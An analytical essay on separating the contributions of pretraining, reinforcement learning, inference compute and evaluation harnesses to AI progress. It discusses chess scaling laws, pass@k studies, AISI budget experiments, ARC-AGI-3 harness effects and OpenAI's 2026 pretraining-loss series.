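Between 50 and 680 million parameters, the best RL share of compute rises by about 7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Extending that trend to a trillion parameters gives about 50%, the same split xAI showed for Grok 4. This match is not evidence that xAI's decision was right.

The largest pretraining run in the chess experiments took 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and frontier runs take more than a million times as much. Even within the experiments, the law was less accurate for the largest models. When the researchers left out the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their results from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points for the other sizes. The straight line for RL must also fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

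Pretraining loss also falls at different rates in chess and language. In both, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as a power of the number of training tokens, but the exponent is 0.68 for these chess models and about 0.28 in the best-known estimate for language. The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depends on how quickly the gains from pretraining diminish, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages for language models. Chess puzzles also test only one skill, while a language model's pretraining supports thousands of uses for which its developer has no RL tasks. A scaling law for puzzle scores doesn't measure those benefits.

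The calculation also treats every FLOP as equally expensive. An RL FLOP usually costs more because RL uses chips less efficiently, so a developer with a fixed dollar budget should buy fewer RL FLOPs than the law implies.

The researchers also checked the general pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it mostly on mathematical text, saved versions after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. This is good evidence that the dependence on pretraining isn't limited to chess. But the experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't establish the best split of compute between pretraining and RL for language models.

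### Does RL teach new abilities?

A higher score after RL can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Pachocki's view that RL elicits abilities from pretraining is a version of the second explanation. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

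pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 30%. With 128 attempts, the base model would have a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the RL model would almost certainly solve the first and still fail the second, for an average of 50%. RL has made this model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

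*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the earlier versions caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts at each.

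A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to very hard questions. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered correctly. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate a stronger one did increase the number of problems it could solve. This matches what we saw with R1, whose reasoning examples passed on abilities from other models.

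RL is still useful despite this result, since users rarely want to search through 128 answers for the correct one. The result also can't establish a permanent limit, because the models had received little RL by frontier standards.

### Replies and newer evidence

One reply is that RL needs more training time. In the ProRL project, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

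Another reply is that new abilities can come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes long solutions possible by improving simple steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves it 12% of the time. RL could then be said to teach the model to solve the problem, even though it only elicits the individual steps, because no realistic number of attempts would have revealed the solution in the base model.

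The chess experiments showed both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also made correct moves more likely when the fine-tuned model had given them a probability below 5%, but it reinforced some wrong moves too. A move with a 5% chance would turn up at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time, so it isn't new by the pass@k test. Finding three such moves in a row would take about 8,000 attempts. RL clearly raised the chance of success with one attempt. With 16 attempts, it helped the smallest model but did little for the larger ones, which often gained more from further pretraining.

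The broadest test from 2026 supports the view that RL seldom extends what a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL models with their starting models, using eight answers to each problem. It divided the gains into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering before the token limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain from problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the corresponding loss from problems that the RL model finished but got wrong in all eight.

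On physics problems, at the token limit used in each model's training, the average gain was 4.6 points. Reliability accounted for 2.6 of them, finishing for 1.7 and reach for only 0.3. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With only eight attempts, a starting model will miss many problems that it could solve with hundreds. This should inflate the measured reach, which makes the small result more convincing. ProRL v2, a later version of the model behind the first reply, was among the 20. Its whole gain on physics at the training limit came from finishing.

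More inference compute can also help models finish their answers. Yang looked at problems on which RL had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the RL models scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. RL had reduced the number of tokens needed for these problems, and a user could have obtained the same improvement by paying for longer answers.

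Yang's comparison is limited because all 20 models started from versions that could already reason at length, mostly from imitating a stronger reasoning model. Those versions may already have learned much of what RL can teach. The main physics set also excluded problems that another model, from a separate training experiment by Yang, never solved before RL, though Yang checked the result on an unfiltered set.

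*AuXSpec* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. After RL, the model solved 88.2% of the test problems with eight attempts and 96.3% with up to 256. The fine-tuned model it started from solved 85.7% with up to 256. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed one that the starting model had solved. Its lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had few problems left to solve, so more attempts might narrow the lead further.

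These results are compatible if RL extends a model's range mainly where pretraining has given it some ability, but not much. School mathematics is common in pretraining text, while formal specifications are rare. Cursor's finding that RL raised Composer 2's best result over several attempts is also consistent with this explanation, since the model was learning to use Cursor's own tools. RL does need some existing ability to build on. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that if the base model is too weak, RL can fail to learn even very simple combinations of steps, because correct steps too rarely lead to a correct final answer.

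*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines individual solutions and attributes RL's contribution on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Yang is more sceptical, because nine out of ten apparently new steps in a checked sample also appeared in the starting models' answers. But if one decision determines whether a solution succeeds, a small change in behaviour can produce a large gain in score.

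### How much of an RL gain belongs to pretraining

We can divide the credit without settling whether RL teaches new abilities or only elicits existing ones, because the gain from RL depends on pretraining either way. RL can only elicit abilities the base model already has, and it can teach new ones only if the base model succeeds often enough for RL to have something to reward.

The chess study lets us estimate all four scores that are missing for frontier models. The scores in this table come from the study's fitted curves for two models of different quality, on puzzles of medium difficulty. The scores before RL are less certain because their curve fits less closely.

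| | Before RL (after fine-tuning) | After 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base model (loss 0.50) | 10% | 24% |
| Better base model (loss 0.45) | 17% | 43% |

Better pretraining and RL together add 33 points. RL adds 14 points to the weaker base model (42% of the total gain) and 26 to the better one (79%). Better pretraining adds 7 points before RL and 19 after it. Twelve points appear only when the model has both, so a comparison that credits all 26 points to RL includes 12 that also depended on the better base model.

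## One model, different inference budgets

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with less RL, but they can limit how much compute the finished model uses. Running one model at several budgets, for example with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, isolates the effect of inference compute. The result still depends on the harness and the rules for ending a run.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

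Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran such a study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been saved.

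The models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, including the tokens they read. When a model's context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as solved if any was correct. The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, bringing the total to twelve models.

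The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the highest one in common use. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the limit.

| Benchmark | Highest usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
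| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks negligible only because the usual token limit was already close to the study's. For each tenfold increase in tokens, the gain is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

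The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on twelve problems and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the gain came from telling the model whether each answer was right. Submitting more than one answer added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Someone with an open question usually can't provide such feedback. Even without it, the study scored each model on its best answer, and counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

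### What a flat curve means

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having levelled off when its score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By that measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks. On HealthBench, all six models tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the older Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally improved for longer.

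A curve can also flatten because a test limits turns or time rather than tokens. Public tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop a model after 50 to 250 turns, and those on TerminalBench stop it after 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task. The researchers estimate that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 473,000 tokens. A model with a 50-turn limit therefore gains almost nothing from a budget of 10 million tokens, even if it could have solved more problems by continuing.

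The researchers take this warning from earlier work, but the plateaus in their own results mostly had another cause. A separate language model ended a run when the tested model had given three equivalent answers in a row. This rule ended 86% of the failed runs with feedback on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of these models had run out of new answers, though some might have found one if the run had continued. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs used up their tokens, which is consistent with the rising curve on that benchmark.

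Readers of published scores often can't check for such limits. Of the 61 sources the researchers examined, 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no turn limit.

### How a small budget hides progress

Newer models generally did better at large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, their scores also rose more steeply with each tenfold increase in tokens. On the other three benchmarks, how steeply scores rose was only weakly related to a model's age.

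*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped models by half-year of release and found no consistent trend in steepness either. That analysis relied largely on question-and-answer benchmarks such as AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, so it doesn't contradict AISI's results. It also found that newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked.

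If newer models have steeper curves, a test at a small budget understates how much they have improved. AISI measured this with a time horizon for hacking tasks, like METR's but with a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger limit. For example, a horizon that doubled every four months at the small limit would double every two and a half months at the large one.

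The likely reason is that longer tasks take more tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a small limit, a newer model that could do such a task appears no better than an older one that never could. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

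A model's score also depends on how its token budget is divided. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten short runs instead of using them all in one long run, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any run succeeded. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs. A test that gives every model many short attempts can therefore also understate what the newest models can do.

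### Two unsolved problems, or five

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes a test with much harder problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Five models tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

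A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A difference of two problems is small, but it probably wasn't luck, because Astra solved both every time Epoch repeated them. The test can't rank the other four models because they all scored zero, though they might have differed at a larger budget.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems at least once.

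| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped all of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. If the $220,000 includes the benchmark run, the extra attempts cost about $200,000, or about $67,000 for each additional problem solved.

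These numbers give a rough curve that rises from two problems solved at $300 to five at $620, then stays flat, although the extra attempts cost very roughly $1,600 each on average. Epoch warns against treating the extra results as a benchmark score, because the setup and number of attempts varied. The agent can also check how much of its budget remains, so it may work differently under a $300 limit than in the first $300 of a longer attempt.

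The harness made the task harder in one respect, because a model had to write its proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the proof. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. In some of the failed attempts, a model may therefore have found a proof but been unable to formalise it within $300.

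According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch lists no inference budgets for those proofs, so we can't add them to Astra's curve.

### One model in two harnesses

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. The benchmark tests models on simple puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

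| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter adds 36 points and lowers the cost by a third.

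This table contains all four scores needed to separate the effect of the harness from the effect of reasoning. The full set was missing for the Claude models. Going from no reasoning in the standard harness to maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter adds 63.4 points. If we change the harness first, that adds 61.5 points and the reasoning then adds 1.9. If we change the reasoning first, that adds 27.5 points and the harness then adds 35.9. The order matters partly because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves almost no room for extra reasoning to raise the score in the better harness.

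More reasoning also tended to make the test cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves and tokens once it had worked out a game. Reasoning effort is therefore a poor proxy for spending, and a chart of Astra's score against dollars would slope downward.

OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

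OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what its customers use. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. When both models run in the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement and can't come from OpenAI's context management.

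### Beyond the compute used in training

Compaction lets a model work on a task for longer than its context would otherwise allow, perhaps longer than on any task it met during RL. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether the extra work still helps. For example, if a model's RL rollouts never exceeded 100,000 tokens, its score may stop rising after 100,000 tokens of thinking, or it may still be rising at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

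A single very long rollout would hardly teach a model to work at that length, so Tillman doesn't use the absolute maximum. The boundary, N, is the amount of compute per task such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which scores stop rising. The slope, p, compares the gain beyond N with the gain expected from the earlier curve:

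p = (score at C − f(N)) ÷ (f(C) − f(N))

Here C is the compute used on the task, and f is a curve fitted to the scores below N. If the curve predicts 20 more points and the model gains 10, p is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving with more inference compute at about their training limit. He believes developers began to master extrapolation beyond that limit only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can detect small steps of progress, as in mathematics and hacking. AISI's results fit this, since scores on hacking tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens, while HealthBench scores stopped rising at 16,000.

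They don't establish that the models were extrapolating, however, because outsiders don't know N, as Tillman acknowledges. A newer model may keep improving for longer because its developer used longer rollouts in RL. AISI's token counts also include text that the model read. If a harness counts the whole context at each step, an agent that takes 500 steps with 100,000 tokens of context is counted as using 50 million tokens, although it may have written only a small fraction of them. To test for extrapolation, researchers would need the distribution of compute per task in training. DeepSeek disclosed part of this information for R1-Zero when it published the length limits for the model's rollouts.

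How much of a gain we should credit to inference depends partly on whether the model can make use of longer thinking than it was trained on. If it can, the developer can get a further gain from inference compute alone. Otherwise, the developer has to train on longer rollouts first, so the gain takes both RL and inference compute.

### Comparing whole curves

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a comparison uses only one budget for each model.

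| Cost per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Newer model | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 |

At $1 per task, the newer model is only 2 points ahead, so a test with that limit would miss most of the progress. When each model gets its best budget, the newer one leads by 35 points, 80 to 45, but it costs $1,000 per task and the older one costs $100. The scores alone don't show that tenfold increase in cost.

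Comparing the two curves avoids both mistakes. At $100, the newer model leads by 19 points because of better training or other changes to the model. The other 16 points require spending ten times as much, which raises only the newer model's score. The newer model also matches the older one's best score for about $6.50 instead of $100.

A fair comparison should run both models in the same harness with the same stopping rules, over a range of budgets wide enough to show where each curve levels off. If a developer's own harness works better, its results should be plotted as a separate curve. The horizontal axis should show dollars, since one model's tokens can cost much more than another's, and the cost should include failed attempts. Prices should be dated because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly.

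Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b comes close to this, though with tokens instead of dollars. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute. Each ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher throughout, but which model gained more per extra token depended on the benchmark, so no single number could describe what the extra training compute was worth on all of these tasks. The larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in conversations with customers.

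Dollars per task can also mislead when tasks have very different lengths, because a longer task costs more for a person too. Redwood Research proposes plotting the longest task a model can do against its cost as a share of what a person would charge, so that only a rise in that share counts as inference scaling. METR (2026) also treats ability as a score that depends on spending, and notes that comparing agents with people requires a common unit such as dollars.

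AISI's hacking results allow a rough version of this calculation. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon was 2 hours, which is 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. With a limit of 50 million tokens, it was 14 hours, or about 3.6 million tokens per hour. The limit grew 20-fold and the horizon grew 7-fold, so the tokens allowed per hour of work grew about 2.9-fold. Only that 2.9-fold increase is inference scaling by Redwood's definition. The calculation uses token limits rather than the tokens the models actually used, so the true split could differ.

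## OpenAI's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text, whereas a benchmark score also depends on the post-training, the inference budget and the harness. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly in 2026. If the measure is sound, most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from work done after pretraining, and pretraining improved quickly again in 2026.

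Pachocki published the series to support his proposal that developers agree on limits for future models, tied partly to this measure. He did not set a first limit or date, as the business news site PYMNTS notes.

### How log-perplexity works

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the average pretraining loss per token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and record the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

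Suppose that a test text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. Then

log-perplexity = (0.105 + 0.223 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 4 = 0.83

Perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

The hard token accounts for more than two thirds of the loss. If a better model gives that token a probability of 15% instead of 10% and does no better on the other three, log-perplexity falls from 0.83 to 0.73. A small change in the average can therefore come from a large improvement on the few tokens that are hard to predict.

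Small differences in log-perplexity also add up over a longer text. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million (e^15) times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

### A flat stretch and a steep one

OpenAI tested its models on a part of its own codebase held out of training. Pachocki's text gives the loss values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and his chart shows the others. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, says that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data, in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

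The last column of the table converts log-perplexity into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (a geometric mean).

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | close to GPT-5.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | |
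| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | roughly 0.82 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Internal model | unreleased | about 0.73 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have taken nearly seven years.

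The acceleration is clear, but the factor of seven is less certain. Fitting two joined lines means estimating four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the breakpoint) from only 13 OpenAI models. The early slope also averages over uneven progress. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, and after that the loss hardly changed. At the early slope of 0.022 a year, that improvement would have taken more than three and a half years.

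thezvi puts GPT-4.5 level with the much later GPT-5.5. By that comparison, the lowest pretraining loss OpenAI had reached would have dropped in February 2025, stayed level for about a year and then dropped again. The first part of the 2026 fall therefore only brought OpenAI back to the level of GPT-4.5, which it had found too expensive to keep offering.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. This is well above the slow rate and well below the fast one. The faster fall in 2026 may last, or OpenAI may have been making up for a delay. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range four to six months after GPT-6.2, while at the four-year average it would take a year or more. The unreleased model is already halfway from GPT-6.2 to 0.70, which favours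 the faster rate.

### Better models on an equally good base

OpenAI's models got much better at tasks between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss barely changed. According to SemiAnalysis, by January 2026 graders judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human expert's in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. But its base model was hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting OpenAI's code.

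GPT-4.5 had a better base model than the GPT-5 models of 2025, but without RL for reasoning it did far worse than GPT-5 in competition mathematics. Its lower loss made more difference on factual questions, where reasoning helps less.

This supports thezvi's view that almost all of OpenAI's progress in this period came after pretraining. That category includes RL, inference compute and better harnesses, and the loss series doesn't show how much each contributed.

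OpenAI's pretraining research may still have made progress while the loss stayed level, because a developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller model instead of lowering the loss. Pachocki's chart doesn't show this kind of progress, but a smaller model needs less compute for every rollout during RL and every token it generates afterwards. Pretraining can also add skills that a test on code doesn't measure, such as understanding images or speech. The two-period reading therefore describes only how well OpenAI's base models predict code. It probably understates what pretraining contributed before 2026, though the gains from reasoning were so large that this can hardly overturn the result.

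### Did o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model?

The flat stretch in loss is also consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. If OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a much better base, its loss should have been clearly lower than GPT-4o's. Before 2026, only GPT-4.5 shows such a drop, and SemiAnalysis does not include it among the models that share GPT-4o's base.

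SemiAnalysis also correctly predicted in January 2026 that progress would become even more rapid because OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems". Thezvi dates the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining from GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain's breakpoint falls in February. The prediction's accuracy makes it more likely that SemiAnalysis had good information about OpenAI's base models.

But the loss series can't confirm the claim, because two separately trained models can have the same loss. A flat loss curve is equally consistent with Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, provided that GPT-4.1 predicted code about as well as GPT-4o. A small difference in loss wouldn't refute SemiAnalysis's claim either, since OpenAI may have continued training the old base model on newer text.

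Whether OpenAI kept exactly the same parameters makes little difference to the share of the gains credited to pretraining. If it trained a second base model with similar methods and compute, and got a similar loss, pretraining still explains little of the improvement in reasoning. Reuse matters more for counting compute, because a developer that repeats the pretraining run uses that compute again without any visible gain in quality.

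### What pretraining creates and later training brings out

Pachocki instead concludes from the same history that pretraining is the hard-to-predict step that creates a model's abilities, and he describes the rest as "targeted elicitation".

His main example is GPT-4. He writes that at a log-perplexity of about 0.91, it could use a chain of thought productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On this view, o1 and its successors drew on an ability that had existed since 2023, which would explain how OpenAI made so much progress with base models no better than GPT-4's.

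Pachocki has held a version of this view since at least May 2025, when he said that reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights* reports. He also questioned whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages.

In the new post, Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. He writes that chain-of-thought reasoning leads to a "drastic increase in capabilities" without lowering the loss. The series is good evidence of when base models improved, but not of how much that mattered compared with RL. Even if RL taught a model new skills, its base model's loss would be the same. Testing whether RL elicits existing skills or teaches new ones requires experiments that compare models before and after RL, and their results are mixed.

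Pachocki's strongest evidence for the importance of loss comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Thezvi doesn't doubt this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the results, because everything else was improving at the same time. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credited RL and alignment work along with pretraining. To isolate the effect of the better base model, OpenAI would have to give an older one the same RL and inference budget, then test it on the same problems.

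Pretraining and RL may both have contributed to the mathematical results. In the chess experiments, RL improved better-pretrained models more. If the same is true of language models, OpenAI's better base models in 2026 would also have made its RL more effective. It would then be as misleading to credit the mathematical results to pretraining alone as to credit the progress of 2025 to RL alone.

Loss is also a poor predictor of which abilities a model will have. Pachocki says nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss values. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well will also predict the mistakes people commonly make in it.

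### More compute or better methods in 2026?

Pachocki credits the steep fall in pretraining loss mostly to research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. He credits a smaller part to automation, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Log-perplexity alone can't separate the effects of research and compute either, because it measures a base model's quality, not the scale of its training run. Larger models don't always predict text better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, found that Meta's Llama 4 Scout predicted text substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in log-perplexity came from larger runs.

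Even that chart wouldn't show how impressive a given improvement is, because that depends on how much of the loss is avoidable. No model can reach a loss of zero, since some of the text in any test is unpredictable, such as the arbitrary name that a programmer chooses for a variable. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know how low the loss can go.

The next table shows the effect for the fall in loss from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2. The last column assumes that every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss, which is roughly what the best-known scaling law for language implies.

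| Assumed floor | Share of the avoidable loss removed | Increase in compute that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 25% | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 19 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | about 70 times |

By the estimates given earlier, GPT-6 Astra used 15 to 40 times as much compute as GPT-4, including RL. If GPT-6.2's base model used a similar amount and the floor is near 0.5, extra compute could explain the whole fall in loss. If the floor is 0.6, OpenAI would also have needed considerably better data or methods. Without knowing the floor, an outsider can't tell whether compute or research contributed more.

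The floor also means that a drop of a given size is a larger achievement when loss is already low. With a floor of 0.6, the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 removed 21% of the loss above the floor, while a drop from 0.84 to 0.76 removes 33%. Pachocki expects log-perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, even though each further gain means a larger leap in intelligence. Progress could then be rapid even if the chart shows a slowdown, and the acceleration of 2026 may be greater than it looks from the slopes.

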